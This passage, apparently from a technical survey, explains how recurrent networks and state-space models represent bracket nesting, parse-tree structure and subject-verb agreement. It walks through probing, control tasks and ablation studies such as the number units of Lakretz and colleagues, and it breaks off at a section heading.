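This code is simple, but it is spread across several units. Depth is the sum of all six units in the cell state, and the sum of the first unit of each slot in the hidden state shows whether the current bracket is round. Both sums are linear directions. Plotting the units one at a time would reveal, for example, a unit that is on whenever a square bracket is open at level two, which is easy to interpret but much narrower than "inside square brackets". With more bracket types, each slot stores the type's number in binary along with its bitwise inverse, so a weighted sum can still pick out each type.

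A single unit can also store a stack, though not in a simple form. Suppose the unit starts at 0, and at each opening bracket it divides its value by 4, then adds 0.25 for a round bracket or 0.75 for a square one. Two open brackets then give 0.3125 for `((`, 0.8125 for `([`, 0.4375 for `[(` and 0.9375 for `[[`.

| Stack | Value | Outer bracket | Current bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `( (` | 0.3125 | round | round |
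| `[ (` | 0.4375 | square | round |
| `( [` | 0.8125 | round | square |
| `[ [` | 0.9375 | square | square |

A threshold at 0.5 on the unit's value gives the current bracket. But the outer bracket alternates as the value rises, so no single threshold recovers it, even though the unit stores it perfectly. A code is therefore not necessarily linear just because one unit holds all the information. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold about 15 symbols in a scheme like this, and they think training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged solutions.

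### Which of these does training find?

The first results on two types of bracket were poor. Suzgun and colleagues trained four-unit LSTMs on Dyck-2, and the best scored 48 per cent on new strings of the lengths used in training and about 1.5 per cent on longer ones. In the plots, the cells seemed to be doing some complicated form of counting.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, got 99.5 per cent at the trained lengths. They suggest that they tuned the training settings more thoroughly, and report that the result held within the constraints of the earlier set-up. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, their LSTMs scored 75.1 per cent, but 99.6 per cent when they capped the depth at ten. Depth was therefore a bigger obstacle than length, as one would expect of a network with a limited number of places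 to store open brackets.

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, for 2 to 128 bracket types and maximum depths of three and five. After 20 million training symbols, the error on closing brackets was below 1 in 10,000, on strings up to twice as long as those in training. For the larger languages, training had covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not simply memorised each one. Because the experiments measured only predictions, they show that networks of this size can learn the task, but not whether the trained networks use slots.

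Bhattamishra and colleagues used a single-layer feedforward probe to recover the depth from the cell state of a trained LSTM with 100 per cent accuracy. They read the contents of the stack with ten linear classifiers, one for each level, which also worked on strings longer than any in training. However, they trained these classifiers together with the LSTM, so training rewarded the LSTM for making its stack linearly readable. The result shows that an LSTM can keep such a stack, but not that it would do so if trained only to predict brackets.

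An interchange intervention would be more informative. If an LSTM has a slot for level two, moving that part of the state from a run on `( (` into a run on `( [` should make the LSTM close with a round bracket instead of a square one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies both probes and interventions to small transformers trained on 20 types of bracket, where both can be checked against the true stack.

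### Nested arithmetic

Arithmetic has the same kind of nesting, but the network must also track numbers. Hupkes and colleagues trained 15-unit GRUs to read fully bracketed sums of whole numbers from −10 to 10 and output the answer at the end. They tested whether the networks worked bracket by bracket or kept a running total.

The recursive strategy, as Hupkes and colleagues call it, evaluates 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2) one bracket at a time. It sets the 8 aside, computes −2 and then −4, and subtracts −4 from 8 to get 12. This requires a stack of unfinished results and a stack of signs. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total, which goes from 8 to 3 after the 5, 10 after the 7 and 12 after the 2. It doesn't need a stack of results, but it still needs a stack of signs, because when the inner bracket closes, the network has to return to the sign that applied outside it.

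Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the intermediate values of each strategy from the state of the best GRU. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. Another probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted, with at least 98 per cent accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93 per cent on those with nine.

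This is good evidence against the recursive strategy, at least if a network using that strategy would store its results linearly. The linear encoding of the running total is less surprising. The GRU's output layer reads out the final answer linearly, so training directly rewards a state from which a weighted sum can extract a total.

The match with the cumulative strategy was also imperfect. That strategy should handle expressions like 9 − (4 − (3 − 1)) easily, because all the brackets close at the end and the network never has to return to an earlier sign. Yet the probes did badly on such expressions, and the GRU performed much worse on them than on expressions that nest to the left. The probes' predictions also changed gradually, whereas the true running total jumps and then stays constant. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU follows the cumulative strategy only roughly.

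They also plotted the activations of all 15 units on three expressions. The first and twelfth units changed sharply when the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, although the twelfth had hardly any weight in the output layer. The tenth looked as though it might follow the scope of a minus sign (the bracketed stretch the minus applies to), which would make it the closest counterpart here to the quotation unit. But Hupkes and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and they turned to probes because such plots did not allow firm conclusions.

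### State-space models

In a state-space model such as Mamba, the update has the form

$$h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where the multiplier $A$ and the increment $B$ depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, worked out what such models can represent. Counting is easy: the multiplier is always 1 and the increment is +1 or −1, just as in an LSTM cell with its gates fully open.

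Identical opening and closing quotation marks are a problem, however, for Mamba and many similar models, because their multiplier is never negative. Sarrof and colleagues proved that no model with this restriction can track, at finite precision and in texts of arbitrary length, whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. In a run of identical marks, each unit in the first layer gets the same multiplier and increment every time, so its value can only keep moving in one direction or settle, not alternate. These models therefore find nested brackets easier than a quotation toggle, the opposite of the order for LSTMs. A model has less need for the toggle in ordinary prose, since a space usually comes before an opening mark and after a closing one.

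These limits depend on the model's arithmetic. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that a model with non-negative multipliers cannot track whether a count is odd or even in floating-point arithmetic, but can with unsigned integers. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) finds that state-space models with fixed-width numbers can recognise only languages that need a finite memory, so unlimited counting requires unlimited precision.

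Nesting to a fixed depth needs only a finite memory, and Sarrof and colleagues proved that two layers are enough. The first layer counts the depth, and the second stores the last bracket that opened at each level. When a bracket closes, its entry stays until another bracket opens at the same level, whereas a stack would erase it. The current depth determines which entry is used. The number of units grows with the maximum depth times the logarithm of the number of bracket types, as in the construction by Hewitt and colleagues.

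The resulting code is different, though, as four short strings show.

| Text so far | Depth | Last opened at level 1 | Last opened at level 2 | Current bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( [` | 2 | round | square | square |
| `[ (` | 2 | square | round | round |
| `( [ ]` | 1 | round | square | round |
| `[ ( )` | 1 | square | round | square |

If separate parts of the state store the depth and the two entries, the two "round" rows have the same average state as the two "square" rows, so no weighted sum can separate them. The depth and each entry have linear codes, but the current bracket does not, and the model has to compute it with a later non-linear step. Two networks could both close every bracket correctly even if only one of them has a linear code for the current bracket.

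Sarrof and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols, but the researchers left open whether the models had learned this stack-free method. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the theoretical result to Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer that multiplies its state by a matrix. Even when the matrix has only positive eigenvalues, the counterpart of a positive multiplier, the layer can represent a class of languages that includes nesting to any fixed depth.

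A model does not always learn what it can represent. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained small Mamba-2 models on a task in which some symbols store a bit and others undo the latest store, so the model must recover the previous bit. A two-layer model got 98.55 per cent of sequences right at the lengths used in training. On sequences that stored 11 bits and then undid ten of them in a row, it got 41.10 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. It had apparently learned to flip the current bit at each undo, which works whenever the last two stored bits differ. Zhou attributes the failure to training, but concedes that the proof by Sarrof and colleagues may not apply to Mamba-2, in which all the units in a head (one of the parallel parts of a layer) share a single multiplier.

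## Phrases and parse trees

Most phrases have no marks like brackets to show where they begin and end. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the word "who" marks the start of a clause inside another, but nothing marks where the inner clause ends. Linguists describe this structure with trees. A constituency tree groups words into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, for example an adjective to its noun and a subject to its verb.

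Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a plain recurrent network with 70 hidden units on sentences generated from an artificial grammar with about two dozen words. Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code, so the input did not show which words were nouns or verbs, or which were singular or plural. Verbs had to agree with their subjects. "Chase" required an object, "see" allowed one and "walk" could not take one. Nouns could take relative clauses, and the nouns in those clauses could take relative clauses of their own.

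An earlier network had failed to learn from the full mixture of sentences, so Elman trained this one in four stages. The first stage had no relative clauses, and by the last stage 75 per cent of the sentences contained them. After training, the network's predictions were close to the actual probabilities of the next word, with a mean cosine of 0.85. For example, after "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb and not an object for "chases", since "boys" already fills that role.

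To find out how the network did this, Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states. This method finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, called a component, is linear because it is a weighted sum of all 70 units. Elman plotted the state's position along a few components after each word, which gave a trajectory for each sentence.

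The second component tracked the number of the main subject. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two trajectories separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical relative clause, and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters. The quotation unit has a similar time course, but the signal for subject number lies along a direction rather than in a single unit.

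Components 1 and 3 together separated subject nouns from object nouns, and separated verbs by whether they take an object. Components 1 and 11 showed depth of embedding. A main clause traced a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced much the same path in a shifted position, and a clause inside that one was shifted further. The pattern degraded after about three levels. Elman's network reused one pattern and marked the level by the shift, unlike the stack construction for nested brackets, which gives each level its own units.

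Elman called this code distributed because each relevant direction combines several units, as in the two-unit example. He also expected such a code on theoretical grounds. A sentence can have several subjects, so the designer of a network with one unit per grammatical role would have to decide in advance how many subject units to reserve.

The evidence is a set of plots, each showing a pair of components. Seventy components give 2,415 possible pairs, and Elman picked out the informative ones by inspection. He reports that all sentences of the same grammatical form followed the same pattern, so the result does not rest on one sentence, but he gives no error rate. He also noticed that the states in the two relative clauses of "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy" differed, although nothing later in the sentence depends on the earlier clauses. A state can therefore contain distinctions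 that do not help with the predictions, which makes such plots harder to interpret.

### Phrases and constructions in real text

To look for phrases in a network, Strobelt and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with 650 units on the text of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with hand-drawn parse trees. They did not give the network the trees. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" in LSTMVis, the matches were all noun phrases, with different opening words. When they selected a stretch beginning "has invited", the matches were verb phrases.

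They then checked this outside the tool. For every annotated phrase of two or more words, they listed the units that stayed above the threshold throughout. They treated each list as a vector of ones and zeros and applied principal component analysis. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions of the plot. Since the vectors record only whether each unit stayed above the threshold, the exact activations aren't needed to tell the two types apart.

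Whether the network represents phrases as such is less clear. Noun phrases consist mostly of articles, adjectives and nouns, and verb phrases mostly of auxiliaries and verbs, so units that respond to word class could produce the same separation. A harder test would use two noun phrases in a row, as in "gave the company a loan". A unit that tracks phrases should respond to the boundary after "company", while a unit that responds only to word class might not. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can only suggest such hypotheses, not confirm them.

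Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for effects of grammatical function, the role a word plays in its sentence. They trained GRUs on image captions, one as an ordinary language model and another to predict a numerical description of the picture. To measure how much a word mattered, they deleted it from the caption and calculated one minus the cosine between the final states with and without it.

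In the network that predicted pictures, nouns such as "baby" and "dog" changed the final state considerably as subjects, but only slightly as the second half of a pair, as in "a cow and its baby". In the language model, the identity of the word explained 36 per cent of the variance in these scores. Adding its position in the caption raised this to 59 per cent, and adding grammatical function as well raised it only to 60 per cent.

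These scores are for the whole state. For single units, Kádár and colleagues measured the mutual information between a unit's activation and the dependency labels of three successive words, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The top unit in the language model was most active on sequences such as "people sitting in", "cookie attached to" and "desserts sitting next". These share few words, but each has a noun followed by a participle and the start of a phrase describing location.

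That is closer to a grammar unit than anything in the LSTMVis study. But a window of three words is short, and captions repeat this construction very often. Kádár and colleagues list only the five contexts in which the unit was most active, and don't count how often it responded to something else. A list of the strongest examples can be misleading, as it was for the unit for the ends of words, which also peaked in the middle of words.

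### Labels higher up the tree

*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) tested how far up the constituency tree a probe could predict labels from a word's vector alone. For "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", the probe was trained to predict four labels: noun for the word itself, noun phrase for its parent ("the cabinet"), prepositional phrase for its grandparent ("to the cabinet"), and noun phrase for its great-grandparent (the whole phrase).

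One of their networks was a language model with four LSTM layers. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent at each layer, where layer 0 is the network's input. The baseline always chooses each word's most frequent label.

| Label | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
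| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

The words alone are enough to predict most parts of speech and most parent labels, so high accuracy on these is weak evidence that the network represents syntax. The grandparent label is more informative, because the second layer improves on the baseline by 24 points. The second layer of a network that Blevins and colleagues had trained explicitly as a parser did hardly better, with 79.2 per cent on grandparents and 66.6 on great-grandparents, although that network's later layers kept improving.

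Blevins and colleagues conclude that deeper layers capture higher levels of the tree. Their results support this for some networks. In a network trained to label semantic roles (who did what to whom), accuracy peaked at the first layer for part of speech, the second for the parent label and the third for the two higher labels. In the language model, however, accuracy peaked at the second layer for all four labels.

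These results do not settle how the state stores phrases, for two reasons. The probe had a hidden layer of 300 non-linear units, so it could have recovered labels that no linear direction encodes. The "language model" was also a pair of models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, whose states Blevins and colleagues joined after training. A forward model that has processed only "the keys" cannot determine whether the phrase will continue with "to the cabinet". The accuracies therefore describe the two states together, not the information either model has when it predicts a word.

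### Distance in the tree as distance between vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the vectors for the words of a sentence contain its whole dependency tree, rather than just labels that each describe one word's surroundings. Their main recurrent example was ELMo, a language model that runs LSTMs over the text in both directions and gives each word a vector of 1,024 numbers.

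They defined the distance between two words in a tree as the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that should turn this into a distance between vectors:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The vectors for words $i$ and $j$ are $h_i$ and $h_j$. The probe subtracts one from the other, applies $B$ to the difference, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Training finds a single $B$ for all sentences that minimises the average gap between this sum and the true number of links, over all pairs of words in each sentence.

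Consider "the old dog slept", where "the", "old" and "slept" each have a direct link to "dog". Those three pairs are one link apart and the other three pairs are two links apart. Suppose a network with four units produces the states in the table, and training has arrived at

$$B = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | State $h$ | After the map, $Bh$ |
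|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| old | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| dog | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |

After the map, "the" and "slept" differ by (1, 0, −1), so their squared distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, matching the two links between them. "Dog" and "slept" differ by (0, 0, −1), which gives 1. The squared distance equals the number of links for all six pairs. In the original states, the squared distance from "slept" is 10 to "dog" but 6 to "the", so using the raw distances would give the wrong link. The map helps by discarding a direction in which the words differ for reasons unrelated to the tree.

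The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. With ordinary distances, "dog" would have to lie halfway between each pair of the words "the", "old" and "slept", which is impossible if the three words are at distinct points. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances back into a tree by linking the words of each sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible. They then counted how many links matched the hand-annotated tree, ignoring which word in each link was the head.

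| Source of the tree | Links correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Input vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large (a transformer), layer 15 | 82.5 |

The important baseline is a layer with random weights, the same size as an ELMo layer. It combines each word with its context but has learned nothing about language, yet it reaches 59.8 per cent. Its trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. Training on text accounts for the other 17 points of ELMo's score.

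A second probe estimates each word's depth, or distance from the root of the tree, as the squared length of $Bh$. On ELMo's first layer it identified the root in 86.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 64.4 per cent for the random network. Neither probe identifies the type of a link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method to the types and directions of links, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both versions to recent models.

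Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in $B$ and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128. That is a small fraction of 1,024 dimensions, but far more than the handful of weighted sums that would make the code a simple pattern. Some of that size is due to geometry rather than ELMo, since an exact fit to a tree of 30 words takes 29 dimensions. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that a non-linear version of the probe did better on BERT, so the linear form may be only an approximation. It also reports that ELMo and BERT matched one scheme for drawing dependency trees better than another in most languages, so a score partly reflects the linguists' conventions.

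A more basic difference from the bracket-matching networks is that their stack, if they have one, has to fit into a single state, whereas the structural probe compares vectors from two different points in the sentence. An LSTM never receives two such vectors together. When it reaches the later word, it has only whatever trace of the earlier word remains in its state. The tree that Hewitt and Manning recovered is therefore a property of the whole series of vectors, and may not be contained in any single state.

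### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The main objection to all these results is that a probe is itself a trained model. Given vectors that identify each word and enough annotated examples, it could learn to tag or parse without using any grammatical information from the network. Hewitt and Manning argue that their probe can't do this, since it fails on ELMo's input vectors. But those vectors don't encode word order, so they give the probe little information for parsing.

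Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45. If "dog" was assigned the preposition tag, it counted as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the tag for each word. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word a rule to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

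They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results on ELMo's first layer with default settings. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
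| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the probe with a hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but far better at memorising meaningless labels. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, while accuracy stayed at 97.2. Blevins and colleagues used 300 hidden units without a control task, which is another reason for caution about their figures.

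Even the linear probe memorised 71 per cent of the random tags, so using a linear probe does not fully prevent memorisation. For dependency links, the most accurate probes were non-linear, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned all of them for selectivity. They conclude that a linear probe can extract much of ELMo's part-of-speech information, but that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of its information about trees.

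Control tasks also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe exploits this. If so, the higher accuracy does not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

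Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between extracting a feature and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before the representation is known, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty afterward, and $H_q$ is the average loss of a probe $q$. No probe can have a loss below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe underestimates the information, and the best probe underestimates it least. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train.

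Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by this argument, a network's vectors never contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence and computation cannot add such information. No representation of a sentence can therefore hold more syntactic information than its plain text. The remaining question is how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a better definition of ease of extraction.

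Linear probes are still useful here because the question is what form a network stores grammar in, including whether a weighted sum of activations can recover it. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of the amount of information but doesn't show its form. The objection of Pimentel and colleagues is stronger against the claim that a high probe score proves a network has learned syntax.

Later papers narrow what selectivity can measure. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the tags, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomising the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation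 as well as the probe. Selectivity is thus most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors. A difference in selectivity between two layers may only show that one identifies words more clearly.

### Comparing similarities instead of predicting labels

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, compared a network's vectors with parse trees without training a probe. For pairs of sentences, they calculated how similar the vectors were and how similar the parse trees were. They measured tree similarity by counting the fragments that the two trees shared, with the words removed so that shared vocabulary could not raise the score. If the network represents syntax prominently, the two sets of similarities should correlate.

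InferSent is a bidirectional LSTM trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. The similarity between its sentence vectors had a correlation of 0.30 with the similarity between the sentences' parse trees, compared with 0.24 for the same network with random weights and 0.18 for simple word counts. This measure of tree similarity gave less weight to large tree fragments. With full weight for large fragments, the correlation was 0.10 for the trained network and about zero for the other two. The trained network's vectors reflect syntax, but syntax accounts for a small part of what makes two of them similar.

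A low correlation does not rule out a clear syntactic code in part of the vector, because this method compares whole vectors. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore also measured each sentence's similarity to 200 reference sentences, once using vectors and once using trees, and trained a linear regression to predict the tree similarities from the vector similarities. The trained network now scored 0.71, but the random one scored 0.51 and word counts 0.50.

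Their experiments with arithmetic give stronger evidence that syntactic depth can be predicted even from a random network. A regression on the final state of an untrained LSTM that had read a bracketed sum predicted the depth of the expression's syntax tree with a correlation of 0.80. After the LSTM had learned to calculate the answers, the correlation was lower, at 0.70. Longer expressions tend to be deeper, so the untrained state may simply have reflected length.

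In ordinary language, a good deal of syntax can be read linearly, but from many units at once. Elman's components, the linear probe for parts of speech and the structural probe all combine large parts of the state, and the nearest thing to a single grammar unit covers three words of an image caption. None of these experiments shows that a network uses the syntax it contains. Kádár and colleagues deleted words from the input, but none of these studies changed the state and checked whether the predictions changed. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), which decodes syntactic depth from an LSTM and identifies a unit that tracks syntax, likewise calls the evidence from such probes indirect. A direct test would erase the probed directions, using one of several methods developed since, and measure the effect on the network's grammar.

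## Subject and verb agreement

In "the boys near the car greet", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. After processing "the boys near the car", a language model passes the agreement task if it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Because the task tests syntax through ordinary next-word prediction, researchers can alter the model's state and see directly whether its choice of verb changes.

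An attractor is a noun that comes between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, like "car" in this example. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested LSTMs on Wikipedia sentences with and without attractors. An LSTM trained specifically to predict the number of the coming verb was wrong in less than 1 per cent of cases. An LSTM language model with only 50 units did much worse. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with larger and better-tuned language models. The table gives error rates in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

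| Attractors | 50 units (2016) | 50 units (2018) | 350 units (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 32.6 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | about 50 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | about 65 | 26.1 | 9.7 |
| 4 | about 70 | 34.7 | 13.8 |

Only the lower rows are evidence of syntax. No other noun stood between subject and verb in 94.7 per cent of the 1.2 million test sentences, so a rule that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get almost all of them right.

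A model can also use meaning to choose the right verb. In "dogs in the neighborhood often bark", an example from Jia's (2019) Stanford reading-group post on the paper by Kuncoro and colleagues, a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To remove this clue, Gulordava and colleagues (2018) built nonsense versions of real sentences by replacing each word with a random one of the same grammatical type. Their English LSTM language model chose the right verb in 81.0 per cent of the original sentences and 74.1 per cent of the nonsense ones, so most of its success did not depend on meaning. They released the network, which has two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text, and it became the standard model for work on agreement.

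### The number signal before an error

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes on this network's activations to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. Averaged over the words of a sentence, probes on the second layer's cell state were 91 per cent accurate when the network preferred the right verb and 65 per cent accurate when it preferred the wrong one. For probes on the first layer's cell state, the figures were 76 and 58 per cent.

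To find out when the signal deteriorates, Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences with five words between subject and verb, the third of which was an attractor. They trained a separate probe at each position and tested it at all the others, a method called decoding across time. A probe should work at another position if the network stores number in the same form at both. The probe trained at the subject transferred poorly, but those trained between subject and verb worked well at one another's positions. The network therefore seems to store number in one form at the subject and in a second, more stable form until the verb.

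In the sentences that ended in an error, accuracy fell below chance on the two words after the attractor, so the state tended to indicate the wrong number. But accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before the attractor appeared. Some errors may begin with a subject whose number the network encoded badly, and rare words are one likely cause. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found that 5 of their 32 test items were difficult for their own networks even without an attractor, and four of the five contained the rarest nouns in the set.

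Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to change the state. They paused the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and adjusted the hidden and cell states of both layers to reduce the probe's error. For a linear probe with weights $v$, the adjustment has the form

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,v$$

where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to "plural", $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $\eta$ is the step size, which they set to 0.5. If the subject is plural but the probe gives "plural" only 0.2, the state moves by 0.4 times $v$. If the probe is already nearly certain of the right answer, the state hardly moves.

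After the adjustment, the network processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. The starting figures are slightly below those of Gulordava and colleagues, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not identify why. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network slightly preferred "suggest" before the adjustment. The adjustment lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and left "suggests" almost unchanged, at about −5.7. The scores of the words in between barely changed.

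The gain is smaller than it looks in percentages. Of the 41 original sentences, the network got 35 right instead of 32. The 369 nonsense sentences give better evidence, with a rise from 261 correct to 279. The experiment shows that the network uses the information that the probes detect, but not that it could have corrected itself, because the experimenters supplied the correct grammatical number at each adjustment. The effect lasted until the verb and spread to the gates, which the experimenters had not adjusted.

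### Two units that carry number to the verb

A probe that uses the whole state does not show which units matter. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues looked for the important units in the same network by ablation. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement task every time. Their test sentences came from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

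Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 damaged agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 damaged it only with singular ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 per cent.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
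| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy close to chance on sentences with attractors. When the verb followed the subject directly, or after one or two adverbs, removing either unit made little difference. But distance mattered even without a second noun. In "the boys openly and deliberately greet", removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent.

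On the Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Tests on natural text alone would probably have missed unit 988.

Lakretz and colleagues next examined the gates to see how a unit could store the subject's grammatical number while the network read another noun. They first worked out how an ideal singular unit would behave on "the boy near the cars greets".

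| Word read | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | open | shut | old content erased, number of "boy" written |
| near | shut | open | value kept |
| the | shut | open | value kept |
| cars | shut | open | value kept, and the output gate opens |

The output gate opens at "cars" because the network predicts the verb at that step. With a plural subject, the singular unit should keep its input gate shut and store nothing, while the plural unit should open its input gate and store the subject's number.

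The two trained units closely follow this scheme, except that the input gate is still slightly open on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car keys", for example, the second noun determines the number, so shutting the gate after the first would be a mistake.

Both units store their number as a negative value. The singular unit's output weights to singular verbs are also negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so a strongly negative cell value raises the probability of "greets". The weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into two separate groups, whereas the weights of two arbitrary units the researchers checked do not. The two number units also suppress each other through their connections, which favours a clear choice.

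The network therefore represents long-distance number in a simple activation pattern, in the strictest sense of the term. The evidence is also better than for the quotation unit, because the researchers removed the number units, measured the effect, and traced the connections from the gates to the choice of verb. But the gate plots are averages over all the sentences of a template, so they show a unit's typical behaviour and not how often it stores the wrong number.

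### Short-range units follow the last noun

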